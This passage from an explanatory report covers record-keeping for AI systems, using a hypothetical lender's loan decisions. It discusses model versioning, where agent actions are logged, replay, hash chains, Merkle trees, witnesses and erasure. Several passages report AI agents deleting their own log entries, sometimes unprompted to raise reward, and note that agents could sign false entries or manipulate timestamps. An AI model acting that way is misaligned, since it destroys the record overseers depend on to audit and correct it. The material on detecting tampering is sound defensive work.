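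Suppose the bank saved the conversation but not the version number, which would have taken a few bytes per entry. The date might identify the version if the bank had only one running at a time, but in a staged release, two customers can get different versions on the same afternoon. The bank could not then be sure which version to test, or whether anyone had approved it for this customer. The problem gets worse when the bank looks for other victims. If the faulty version handled 6,000 of 40,000 conversations, staff would have to consider all 40,000 because they could not pick out the 6,000 by version number.

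### When the version number is not enough

A company that logs the version name of a rented model may still not know which model it used, because many names are aliases that the provider can point to a newer model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models over the internet. All nine had dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented names that let customers stay on a fixed version, and only two published a central list of the version each alias currently pointed to. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, has referred to several versions since it became available in May 2024.

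A model's behaviour can change even if its name stays the same. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models to decide on investments in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under the same name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. For instance, its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size.

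Facchini wants every response to identify the model version that produced it. Until providers do that, a deployer can request a dated version where one exists and log both the name it requested and any name the provider returns. It can also send the same few test questions every day and save the answers. A sudden change in the answers would give investigators an approximate date for the version change, though it would not identify the new version.

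Tools change in the same way. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard in which servers describe to the model what their tools do. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports a census of these servers, in which 40.6% of those with more than one version had kept the same name but changed their meaning or destination. The registry that lists the servers does not keep versions of the tool descriptions, so the agent's log needs to include a copy of the description the model received.

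### Where to capture the record

The easiest record to obtain is the agent's own account, such as a closing message like "I checked the payslip and emailed the applicant". It may be the only place where the agent gives a reason for a step. But the agent can leave out an action or describe one that never happened, so its account is poor evidence of what it did. An agent that can write to its log may also delete entries from it. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites research in which agents deleted their own log entries when asked, and sometimes without being asked when doing so raised their reward.

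Most systems capture the record in the application, the software that sends prompts to the model and runs its tool calls. The application has the context, including which user asked, which step came before and which document the model was reading. But it records only what its programmers thought to save. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the application wrote the record.

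Dai and colleagues found an unintended gap in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, the software rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, 19 of 28 records lacked tool calls the model had made, either for this reason or because the software had rejected a call's details. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gap only because they kept a separate log of the messages between the software and the model.

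A gateway is a checkpoint that traffic has to pass through on its way to a model or tool, such as a company's mail server. An AI system that cannot write to the gateway's log cannot delete the record of an email. But a gateway usually lacks context. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a mail gateway lists four emails from an agent's account while the agent's log has three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account, and the gateway's entry does not show which.

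A gateway also misses actions that bypass it, and may miss detail in the traffic it records. In one of Theodoro's experiments, an agent could run a script through a single tool call, and it took 86% of its 1,283 actions that way. The agent's log and the gateway's log each had one entry per script, however many records the script changed. Both logs included the script's contents, but someone would have had to work out what each line did.

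The lender should probably record events both in the application, for context, and at a gateway, for anything that sends data, moves money or changes a customer's file. Wang and colleagues found only a few designs that combine the two. Keeping both logs takes more work, and somebody has to compare them regularly for the second to reveal gaps in the first.

### Linking logs across companies

Two logs are easy to compare only if they share an identifier. Suppose a lender uses another company's AI system and logs a refused loan as application 58213. The provider never receives that number and logs the same event under its own request number. If the provider returns its request number with each answer and the lender saves it, an investigator can match the two entries exactly. Matching by time is less reliable when several requests arrive in the same second.

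Poor matching of log entries can make estimates of missing actions much less reliable. In experiments, Theodoro estimated how many actions were missing from three incomplete logs by looking at how much the logs overlapped. On one set of tasks, the estimated range contained the true number in about 95% of trials when he matched entries by exact identifiers, but in 40% when he matched them by what the action did, because different actions with the same effect looked like one action recorded in several logs.

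Companies may not want to exchange their full logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company share a signed pointer giving an entry's location and number, along with a few harmless details such as the model version. An auditor can follow the chain from one company to the next and ask each for the full entry. This works only if the full entry still exists. If the provider deletes its entries after 30 days and the lender keeps its log for five years, most of the lender's pointers will refer to deleted entries.

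The company responsible for a system may also depend on another company for information about it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to study this problem in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. A firm that builds a hiring system on another company's language model is responsible for the system's compliance with the EU AI Act, but may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show that the system complies. The employer using the system then has even less of this information.

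### Full text, hashes, samples and summaries

The two-kilobyte entry assumed earlier for the lender can hold figures and a decision. An entry that includes the credit report and the exact instructions to the model might take 20 kilobytes. At that size, the 1.8 million entries from 180 days would take 36 gigabytes.

Agents produce far more data than the scoring model. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) measured how much data three agent frameworks kept after a run in which the agent answered questions about files. LangGraph kept 5.1 megabytes per run, AutoGen about 2.5 and InfiAgent about 2.1. If the lender's agent handled 10,000 applications a day at 2.5 megabytes each, it would produce 25 gigabytes a day and 4.5 terabytes in 180 days, 125 times as much as the scoring model. At LangGraph's rate, it would produce about 9 terabytes. These are rough estimates, because processing loan applications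 is different from answering questions about files.

Long runs take up disproportionate space because many agents resend the whole conversation to the model at every turn, and the log saves it again each time. If each of *n* turns adds *c* kilobytes, the log holds *c* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 kilobytes. A run of 100 turns that each add 5 kilobytes has 500 kilobytes of content but takes up about 25 megabytes in the log. The lender can avoid most of this duplication by saving each message once and listing, for each turn, which messages the model received.

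Transcripts can also contain secrets that nobody meant to save. *Soei* (2026) searched 45 sessions of one developer's work with coding agents over five months and found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records from 16 sessions. The agents had repeated secrets in their messages and put them into commands. Software that removed such text before saving reduced the 76 megabytes of raw transcripts to a 15-megabyte log, and the same search found no secrets in it.

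Some logs leave out the text altogether. Examples from *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a collection of logs from agents on the software site GitHub, record the prompt's size and the location of the file that held it, but not the full prompt. To read the original prompt, an investigator would need that file to still exist and be unedited.

A hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data, can help show whether a record has been edited. If the lender logs a hash of the credit report and the bureau keeps the report, an investigator can check that the two match. If the bureau has deleted the report, the hash is useless because nobody can turn it back into text. Hashes also don't hide short items well. Anyone with an ordinary computer can discover a logged income by hashing every whole-euro amount up to a million and checking which result matches, unless the lender added a secret random value before hashing.

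Sampling saves space but makes individual complaints harder to investigate. If the lender keeps a random 1% of its entries in full, it can estimate how often the model refuses people, but there is a 99% chance that it didn't keep the full entry for application 58213. A better plan would be to keep every refusal, override and error in full, along with a random sample of approvals for comparison.

A summary is easier to read than a transcript and contains fewer private details, but whoever writes it has to guess what an investigator will need. Ojewale and colleagues would put hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records that fewer people can open. This seems the best compromise for the lender, provided the lender keeps the fuller records as long as the summaries. Different readers can then see different parts, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends.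 An auditor would see versions and overrides, while an applicant would see only what the system did in their own case, why it did so, who was responsible and how to challenge the outcome.

### How capture fails

Logging software often cuts off long inputs. Suppose it keeps only the first 4,000 characters of each document, and the debt that led to a refusal appears on page three of the credit report. The refusal will look groundless to an investigator, because the log omits a page that the model received. The usual sign of truncation is many entries of exactly the same length, many of them ending mid-sentence. Recording the original length next to the shortened text would make the cut obvious.

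Clocks on different machines drift apart, which can put events in the wrong order. In another of Zhao's invented examples, a person approves an email at 10:02:11, the agent sends it at 10:02:14 and the mail gateway delivers it at 10:02:15. If the gateway's clock were five seconds slow, it would log the delivery at 10:02:10, and the approved email would seem to have been sent without approval. A reply logged before its question is a sign of this fault. Companies can synchronise their clocks, but it is safer to also record which step led to which.

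Entries also disappear when systems are overloaded or crash, which are often the moments an investigator cares about. Many programs answer first and save the log entry a moment later. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent may use a tool. With delayed saving, database crashes in five test runs lost the records of seven decisions that the service had already sent out. Missing sequence numbers or a sudden dip in traffic sometimes reveal a loss, but there may be no sign if the newest entries vanish before anyone copies them.

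The alternative is to save the entry before giving the answer, and to give no answer if saving fails. Shaw ran this version through 70 tests with crashes, network failures and full disks, about 156,000 requests in all, and found no answer without an entry. Saving took about 45% of the server's time per decision when traffic was light, and one customer could get about 58 decisions a second from a laptop. That is easily fast enough for the lender, which makes about one decision every three seconds in an eight-hour day. But the lender would have to accept that it can't make loan decisions while the log isn't working.

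The safer design also logs requests that get no answer and decisions that arrive after the agent has stopped waiting. In Shaw's tests, the log contained all 287 such requests and all 4,548 such decisions. Investigators therefore can't treat an entry that allows a payment as proof that the payment happened, and the log needs a separate entry for the payment itself.

Human review is perhaps the easiest thing to record badly. "Loan officer 17 confirmed" could describe ten minutes of checking or one click on a box. Zhao contrasts a click in an agent's chat window with an approval that names the recipient and includes a hash of the attachment. If the agent later sends a different file, its hash will not match the one in the approval, while the click would seem to cover anything the agent sent. The lender could also record how long the case was open and what the officer changed. If an officer agrees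 with the model 500 times in a row, spending three seconds on each case, the reviews probably mean little, though none of these fields can show what the officer understood.

### Why a logged input may not give the same output

Investigators want to reproduce a decision by running the logged input through the system again. This should usually work with the lender's scoring model if the lender kept version 4.2, the cut-off and the exact input. Language models are harder to replay. They normally pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, the model always picks the word with the highest probability, which ought to give the same answer every time.

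Rerunning a model with the temperature set to zero may not reproduce its original answer, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order of the sums. If two words have almost equal ratings, the difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may change too. Some current models do not let customers set the temperature at all. A model running alone on the company's own machine with a fixed random seed can repeat its answers exactly.

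The software around the model can also prevent an exact replay. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the saved code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a test environment for agents, without generating new model output. With the documented settings restored, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the differences were in the printed output alone, but in one case the same call returned the same response and changed the database differently, which a log of calls and responses would not have shown.

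One way around these problems is to save all the answers from the model and the tools and reuse them during the replay. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that does this and, in its strict mode, stops at the first event that differs from the original run. This kind of replay lets an investigator see exactly how the software reacted to each answer, even if the provider has since retired the model. It cannot show whether the model would give the same answer again. To test that, the investigator has to run the original version of the model many times and count how often it makes the same decision, which is possible only if the provider has kept that version.

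## Making changes to a log detectable

An investigator who reruns application 58213 needs to know that the log entry is still the one the software wrote on 12 March. If the lender keeps its log in an ordinary database, anyone with the right password can change the score from 0.47 to 0.41. A score of 0.47 would have passed under the 0.45 cut-off that applied until 10 March, but 0.41 fails under both the old and new cut-offs, so a reader of the edited entry would have no reason to ask about the engineer's change.

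Cryptography can make changes to a log detectable, but it cannot prevent them. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach call it impractical to stop a dishonest party from destroying digital records in its own custody, and aim only to expose the tampering. These methods also don't detect events that the software never logged.

### Who could alter the log

An outside attacker usually wants to remove the traces of a break-in. In the typical attack described in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025), the attacker exploits a flaw to take control of a machine, the log records the steps of the attack, and the attacker then uses that control to delete the entries. The evidence therefore exists for a short time before the attacker can delete it.

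An administrator already has legitimate access. The lender's database administrator could edit an entry, overwrite this week's log with last week's backup, or switch the logging off for an hour. The company can do all of this and can also replace the logging software and use any signing key it owns.

A newer concern is that the AI system itself may tamper with the log. Agents have deleted their own log entries in research that Theodoro cites, and some designs would also let them falsify entries. In *Agent Audit Trail*, a single-author draft internet standard (Sharif, 2026), the agent signs entries with its own key, so it can sign a false entry as easily as a true one. Sharif acknowledges that an agent that controls its clock could also manipulate timestamps. The lender can reduce these risks by keeping the key and the clock in separate software that the agent cannot reach.

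A method that works against one of these parties may be useless against another. For example, a database password keeps out an attacker, but not the administrator, who already has it.

### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, the most common hash function for logs, turns data of any length into 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. Even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different hash. For example, the hash of the character "1" starts with 6b86b273 and the hash of "2" starts with d4735e3a. Anyone can calculate a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

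A digital signature shows who approved a piece of data. The signer has two linked keys, a private one that makes signatures and a public one that lets anyone check them. If the lender signs the entry for application 58213 and someone without the private key changes the score, the signature no longer matches the entry. But the lender can still change the score and sign the new entry.

Signing entries one by one also fails to reveal deletions. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, another single-author draft standard, points out that each signed record can be valid on its own without proving anything about the collection as a whole. If the lender deletes 50 embarrassing entries, the signatures on the rest are still valid.

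### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each hash depends on its own entry and every earlier one. Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, but a toy version works the same way. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the applicant's score in hundredths and keeps the last two digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is set to 0.

| Application | Score | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
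| 58212 | 62 | 0 × 7 + 62 = 62 | 62 |
| 58213 | 47 | 62 × 7 + 47 = 481 | 81 |
| 58214 | 55 | 81 × 7 + 55 = 622 | 22 |

Suppose someone changes the second score from 47 to 41. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 62 × 7 + 41 = 475, which gives a hash of 75, but the log contains 81. If the editor replaces the 81 with 75, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because 75 × 7 + 55 = 580 gives 80 and the log contains 22. The editor has to recalculate every later hash to hide the change.

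Sharif's draft uses SHA-256 in much the same way. Each entry contains the hash of the whole previous entry. The checker recalculates every hash, confirms that no timestamp is earlier than the one before it, and marks exactly where the chain breaks.

The chain does not reveal entries deleted from the end. If someone deletes the entry for application 58214, the other two still have the correct hashes, 62 and 81, because neither depends on later entries. In *PerceptFence*, Negi and Beshane (2026) acknowledge that the audit log in their tool for AI assistants that watch a user's screen has this limitation. Its hash chain detects edits to the remaining entries, but not a missing tail or entries lost in a crash. Sharif's draft ends each session with a closing entry that should include the number of records. This helps, but an agent that crashes never writes its closing entry, so a deliberate cut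 can look just like a crash.

The chain also fails to reveal changes made by anyone who holds all of it. The lender can change 47 to 41, recalculate the hashes as 62, 75 and 80, and present a chain with no errors. A computer could do the same for 1.8 million real entries in seconds or minutes. Signing the hashes stops an attacker who lacks the key, but it doesn't stop the lender, who has it.

Giving the latest hash to someone else prevents both failures. If an outside auditor wrote down "three entries, 22" on 12 March, neither the shortened chain nor the recalculated one will match that note. A hash given to an outsider is called a commitment, and it fixes the content of the log at that moment. The auditor learns nothing about the applicants from it.

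### Four entries in a Merkle tree

To show that application 58213 belongs to a hash chain of 1.8 million entries, the lender has to supply the hashes of all the later entries, so that the auditor can follow the calculation to the end. Crosby and Wallach estimate that in a log of 80 million events, the evidence for one randomly chosen event would take up 800 megabytes with a hash chain and 3 kilobytes with their tree.

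A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until one is left at the top. Suppose application 58215 has a score of 68. To keep the sums short, use the four scores as the hashes of their entries, and combine each pair by multiplying the left number by 7, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits:

```
              20
           /      \
        81          53
       /  \        /  \
     62    47    55    68
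```

The left pair gives 62 × 7 + 47 = 481, and keeping the last two digits makes its hash 81. The right pair gives 55 × 7 + 68 = 453, so its hash is 53. Together they give 81 × 7 + 53 = 620, so the top hash is 20. Changing 47 to 41 would change the top hash to 78.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. An auditor who holds the top hash, 20, asks about application 58213. The lender hands over the entry and two hashes, 62 and 53. The auditor hashes the entry to get 47, combines 62 with 47 to get 81, and combines 81 with 53 to get 20. Because the result matches the top hash, the auditor knows that the entry is in the log with that top hash. The auditor never sees the entries for applications 58214 and 58215.

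The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries that fit. The lender's 1.8 million entries take 21 levels, because 20 levels hold only 1,048,576 entries and 21 hold 2,097,152. Each proof therefore contains about 21 hashes, or 672 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

A different proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose four more applications arrive and their half of the tree has the hash 45. The new top hash is 20 × 7 + 45 = 185, which shortens to 85. The auditor kept the old top hash, 20, gets the 45 from the lender, and checks that the two combine to make 85. If they do, the old four entries are still there, in the same order. With real hashes, the lender could not find a number that connects the old top hash to a tree containing the edited score. Logs rarely grow by such convenient amounts, so the proof usually needs a few more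 hashes, but its length still grows only with the number of levels.

For a company as small as the lender, the main benefit of an inclusion proof is privacy. It lets the applicant's lawyer check one entry without seeing 1.8 million other people's finances. Speed matters less, because the whole log is only 3.6 gigabytes, at two kilobytes an entry, and an auditor with full access could recalculate everything.

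### Why someone has to keep checking

A commitment gives no protection if nobody compares it with the log. If the lender knows that nobody will ever check a particular top hash, it can rewrite the entries that the hash was supposed to protect. Crosby and Wallach therefore want every commitment to have some chance of being audited.

The design has three roles. Clients create events, a logger stores them, and auditors demand proofs from the logger. Auditors never trust the logger, and they trust a client only while it is submitting an event. The client must pass the logger's new commitment to auditors immediately, so that the client cannot help the logger rewrite the event later. At least one auditor must be honest.

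Crosby and Wallach contrast this with an older approach, forward integrity, which assumes that the logger is honest until some moment and then turns dishonest. Forward integrity protects only the entries made before that moment. It suits a case where an attacker takes over an honest lender's server, but not one where the lender itself might want to mislead a regulator from the first day.

Even the stricter model has a weak point in the lender's case, because the lender owns both the scoring software and the log server. The company under scrutiny is then both client and logger, and the design depends on the client being honest when it submits an entry. The lender's software could submit a false score, and every later proof would confirm it. The model works better when another party helps create the record, such as a credit bureau that keeps its own note of the request.

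Random checks can find widespread tampering but usually miss a few edits. Suppose the lender has altered 100 of its 1.8 million entries since it gave out the top hash. An auditor who asks for 1,000 entries at random has about a 5% chance of picking an altered one. A complaint works much better because it leads the auditor to the disputed entry.

Zhao and colleagues built the logging system Nitro to protect existing entries when an intruder breaks into the machine. It gives each new entry a tag that depends on a secret key, then immediately replaces the key with a new one derived from it by a calculation that nobody can reverse. The intruder can find the current key but cannot recover the old ones, and so cannot forge tags for the entries that recorded the attack. The auditor has the starting key and can recalculate all the tags to check whether entries were changed.

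Zhao and colleagues also designed Nitro to detect the deletion of a log's latest entries. An earlier system stored its tags in readable form beside the log, so an intruder could delete the latest entries and put back an older tag that matched the rest. Nitro encrypts the tags it stores. The researchers ran a real attack that produced 25 log entries and cut the log at random points over 20 runs. Nitro detected the alteration each time and correctly identified the intact entries.

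This protection does not work against an administrator who controlled the machine before the first entry, or against the company, which could read the starting key during setup unless the auditor has some way to keep it secret.

### Split views and witnesses

Even when outsiders hold its top hashes, a company can cheat by keeping two logs and showing them to different people, which is called a split view. The lender could give the regulator a top hash of 78, from the tree with the edited score of 41, and give the applicant's lawyer a top hash of 20, from the tree with 47. Both trees pass every test, so the regulator and the lawyer would discover the trick only if they compared top hashes, and they might never speak to each other.

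Witnesses make that comparison for everyone. A witness is an independent party that signs a log's current top hash. It remembers the last top hash it signed for each log and signs a new one only with valid proof that the log has grown without changes to earlier entries. An honest witness that has signed the top hash 20 will not also sign 78. If the lawyer and the regulator both insist on that witness's signature, the lender can satisfy only one of them.

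According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but detecting split views takes a group. A single witness might be dishonest or have its key stolen. If there are *n* witnesses and every reader requires signatures from at least *k* of them, any two groups of *k* share at least 2*k* − *n* members. With five witnesses and three required signatures, two groups share at least one witness, so the lender has to corrupt at least one to show two readers different versions. Requiring four signatures raises that to three, but readers then can't get enough signatures if two witnesses are offline. They still could if only three were required.

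The calculation assumes that everyone chooses from the same list. If two readers trust completely separate sets of witnesses, the log can show each set a different tree and nobody will notice, according to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project for public logs of signatures.

Witnesses don't need to see the lender's data. In Mih's design, the lender keeps the entries and sends out only a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's size, its top hashes and the time. The lender declares how often it will send checkpoints, so a missing one is a warning sign. Each checkpoint reveals how many entries the log has, and a competitor could use that to work out how many loan applications the lender gets, although the lender could add dummy entries to hide this.

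Entries made since the last witnessed checkpoint have no outside protection. If the lender sends a checkpoint every hour and makes 10,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, it can still rewrite up to about 1,250 of its most recent decisions. It can also backdate a new entry by up to an hour, plus however long the witness takes to respond. Shorter intervals reduce both figures, and a checkpoint is small enough to send every minute.

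Mih also distinguishes between a witness that compares each checkpoint with the last and a service that only time-stamps each checkpoint. The lender could get genuine time stamps for both 20 and 78 from the same service. A witness can't help someone find a lost entry, because it never had the entries.

### Checking that witnesses are independent

Requiring several signatures adds little protection if one party can supply them all. In July 2026, a flaw in sigstore-go, a code library that checks software signatures against public logs, showed how this can happen. Users could set the library to accept a signature only if several logs had recorded it, so that an attacker would have to compromise more than one. But the library counted log entries instead of the separate organisations behind them, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026). An attacker who compromised one log could therefore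 satisfy the rule by forging several entries at different positions in it.

The flaw got a medium severity score of 5.9 out of 10. It did not affect Cosign, a popular tool that uses the library, because Cosign requires only one log. GitLab gives version 1.2.0 as the fix, while the advisory text on Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* recommends 1.1.5, so 1.2.0 or later is the safer choice. The Docker Scout text lists relying on trusted logs as the only alternative to upgrading. Because of the flaw, users with the strictest settings had no more protection against a compromised log than users who required only one log, and they would have seen no warning of this.

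An administrator can test for this kind of mistake by submitting several entries from one log and confirming that the software rejects them. Common ownership is harder to test for. transparency.dev describes a network of 15 small witness devices, built on the same open hardware and kept by custodians in different places. Google's TrustFabric team operates all of them, and transparency.dev calls the team the network's single "reputational unit". Having 15 custodians makes it harder to steal the devices or coerce the people who keep them, but a mistake in the shared software could affect every device.

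The lender would have to ask similar questions about its own witnesses. As Mih's draft says, a server in another department is only a copy. The supplier of the scoring model is a separate company, but it might also want the refusal to look justified. An audit firm is better, though the lender pays its fees. A consumer organisation or the regulator has the least reason to help the lender, if either is willing to run a server.

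Public witnesses are not quite ready for production use. Google's team lists witnesses for development and staging, and transparency.dev's page on them describes the production witness as still in preparation. IPng's *Certificate Transparency*, a page from a network operator, likewise lists a testing witness, a staging witness and a production witness that is under construction. The lender could use the testing and staging witnesses to try out its software, but it would probably need a contract with a named witness before telling a court that its log had a witness.

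### What protection costs

Hashing takes little computing time, and signing takes more. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, with signatures taking up 83% of the running time. Moving the signing to other machines raised the rate to 10,500 a second. These figures come from a 2007 desktop computer, but even that machine could have protected a full day of the lender's decisions in about six seconds.

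Logging every action on a busy computer is much harder, and here the security itself used to cause losses. Zhao and colleagues put several systems through seven stress tests, such as simulating a mail server and compiling the Linux kernel:

| System | Tamper-evident | Log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 4.9% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

QuickLog2 was the best of the earlier tamper-evident systems, and it lost at least 90% of the data in six of the seven tests. An intruder might have got rid of the evidence just by keeping the machine busy. Nitro avoids most of this data loss by giving each processor core its own key and tag, so the cores do not wait for each other, and by moving entries out of memory less often. Under the heaviest load it still lost about one entry in 50. A variant, Nitro-R, saves more time by discarding repeated entries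 before signing, but Zhao and colleagues recommend the ordinary version for financial platforms, where a complete record matters more.

Saving an entry safely takes additional time, often more than any other step. When a program writes to a disk, the computer may report that it has finished while the data is still only in memory, where a power failure would erase it. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured the difference with a prototype that decides whether an AI request complies with a policy, logs the decision and returns a signed receipt. The tests ran on one Apple computer with four workers.

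| When the caller gets the answer | Requests per second | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the entry is safely on disk | 27,193 | 0.14 milliseconds |
| After the entry is safely on disk | about 242 | 16 milliseconds |

If a decision takes effect before its log entry is saved, a crash can erase the evidence, as it did in Shaw's tests. Suppose the lender's system sends the refusal letter for application 58213 and loses power before saving the entry. When it restarts, it continues the hash chain from application 58212, and the chain passes every test. Hashes protect only entries already in the chain, so cryptography can't reveal the loss, and the applicant's letter would be the only sign of the decision.

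Beshane's receipts make this risk visible to the caller by stating whether the log entry had reached the disk when the system answered. Each receipt also identifies the request and the entry. A caller who keeps a receipt saying the entry had reached the disk can later demand the entry and a proof that it is in the log. If the operator can't produce them, the receipt is evidence that something is missing. The prototype still relies on the disk behaving as its manufacturer promises, and a system with a compromised key could sign receipts for two different log histories.

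At 242 requests a second, the lender could save a full day's decisions one at a time in about 41 seconds, so it has no good reason to take the faster option. An agent session with 100 tool calls would wait about 1.6 seconds in total, at 16 milliseconds per call, which is tolerable if each call takes a second or more anyway. A service with thousands of requests a second would have to save entries in groups and hold back each answer until its group was saved.

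The Merkle tree adds very little to this. In Beshane's tests, building and signing a tree over 100,000 entries took 97 milliseconds, and checking one entry's inclusion proof took 4 microseconds.

### Where to keep the log

The main alternatives to a central log with outside witnesses are storage that nobody can rewrite, a blockchain and attested execution.

Write-once storage allows new entries but prevents changes to old ones. Some research systems immediately send each entry to a separate device, so that an intruder who takes over the main computer cannot reach the stored copy. Hashes can't provide this protection because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, software alone cannot stop an intruder from wiping a disk. But Crosby and Wallach point out that write-only appliances are secure only if they operate correctly. The lender, which owns the device, could also unplug it or replace it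 with one that holds a more favorable history.

A blockchain is a log that many computers copy and extend under shared rules. If the lender publishes its top hash on a large public blockchain, the regulator and the applicant's lawyer will both see the same value, and the lender would have to outvote or outspend the whole network to change it. A draft specification from Digital Bazaar lists drawbacks, including high energy use in some blockchains and concentration of wealth in others. Its objection to central witnesses is that they gain power over everyone who depends on them. A private blockchain run entirely on the lender's own machines adds no protection, since the lender can rewrite all the copies.

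Attested execution runs software in protected hardware that signs a statement of which code ran. An attestation can show that an unmodified copy of version 4.2 produced a score of 0.47, whereas the lender's signature shows only that the lender vouches for the number. The hardware can also keep the logging code and its key away from an administrator. However, it has to withstand tampering by someone with physical access to the machine, and even if it does, that person can still cut the power or give the model a false income.

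| Method | Edits to old entries | Split views | Destruction of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Prevents them while the device works and stays in place | No protection | Stops deletion by software, but not removal of the device |
| Central log with witnesses | Reveals them, up to the last witnessed top hash | Reveals them if readers share honest witnesses | Reveals the loss but cannot restore the entries |
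| Top hashes on a public blockchain | Reveals them, up to the last published top hash | Makes them very difficult if readers agree where to look | Reveals the loss but cannot restore the entries |
| Attested execution | Prevents edits through the protected code while the hardware is sound | No protection unless the code also prevents two copies | No protection |

For the lender, a central log with two or three witnesses is probably the best value, with an encrypted copy of the entries at another company in case the original disappears. Spreading full copies among many organisations would make the log harder to destroy, but each extra copy could leak applicants' financial information. Attested execution makes more sense if disputes are likely to be about which model ran. None of the four methods forces a company to hand over an intact log.

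### Erasing personal data without breaking the hashes

An applicant may have a right to erasure, but deleting an entry from a hash chain changes the hashes after it. The usual solution is to keep the personal data out of the chain. The lender stores application 58213 in an ordinary file and puts only the file's hash in the log. If the lender later erases the file, the hash remains and the rest of the log still passes every test.

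The lender adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and erases that number along with the data, so that nobody can recover the details by guessing. This works only if the lender erases every copy, including those in backups. Encrypting each applicant's file with its own key makes that easier, since deleting the key makes all the copies unreadable.

Sharif's draft instead keeps some details inside the chain and replaces a deleted entry with a "tombstone" containing the entry's number, its time and the reason for deletion. The replacement has a different hash from the original, so the next entry no longer matches. To handle this, the tombstone also stores the original hash, and the checker is set to accept the break. This is workable, but it makes it easy for a dishonest company to remove evidence. The lender could delete an embarrassing entry and cite the applicant's privacy.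 An auditor should therefore ask to see the erasure request behind each tombstone, or at least a record of who approved the deletion and under which rule.

When a retention period ends, the lender has to delete thousands of entries at once and may need to show that it deleted only the old ones. It can prove this with Crosby and Wallach's tree. Each entry has a label, and each point higher in the tree has a summary of the labels below it, which is included in that point's hash. In their example, the labels are amounts of money, the summary is the largest amount, and the rule allows the logger to delete all transactions under $4. After deleting a branch, the logger presents the branch's hash and summary, which show that every transaction in it was under $4.

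The lender could give each entry a keep-until date and label each branch with the latest such date in it. If the lender deletes all the entries from early 2028 and an auditor objects, it can prove that the latest date in the missing branch has passed. The dates have to be correct when the entries go in, because changing one afterwards would change the top hash. If a new lawsuit requires the lender to keep some entries longer, it therefore has to list them separately.

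### Renewing signatures on old logs

A signature is convincing only while nobody can forge it. If a lender keeps log entries for five years, a court might examine a 2028 signature in 2033, and by then someone may have broken the signature method. Anyone could then forge a log dated 2028 with a valid signature, and the lender could disown the real one. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break widely used signature methods. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms.

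The lender can deal with this by renewing its signatures before the old method fails. It signs the old top hash again with a newer method and has its witnesses do the same, which gives new evidence that the log existed by that date. The top hash depends on every entry, so one new signature covers all 1.8 million. If the lender waits until the old method has been broken, a new signature shows only that the log existed on the day it was signed again. Old checkpoints in the witnesses' own files would still help, because a forger would have to alter those too.

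Some operators have begun to prepare for quantum computers. IPng lists two public keys for each of its current witnesses, one for a widely used signature method and one for ML-DSA, a standard designed to resist quantum computers, and plans to change the keys every year. Signatures from the smallest version of ML-DSA take 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the older method. Signing each of the lender's 1.8 million entries separately with ML-DSA would add about 4.4 gigabytes, more than the entries themselves take up at two kilobytes each. Signing only an hourly top hash avoids this problem. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, is working on a similar saving for website certificates in *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026).

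Hash functions also weaken over time. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Replacing a hash function takes more work than replacing a signature, because the lender has to hash every entry again with the new function and have its witnesses sign the old and new top hashes together. If the lender has already erased an applicant's file, it can only hash the old hash. The log will still show that an entry existed at that position, but the new function adds no protection for what the entry contained.

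## Monitoring logs for risks while the system runs

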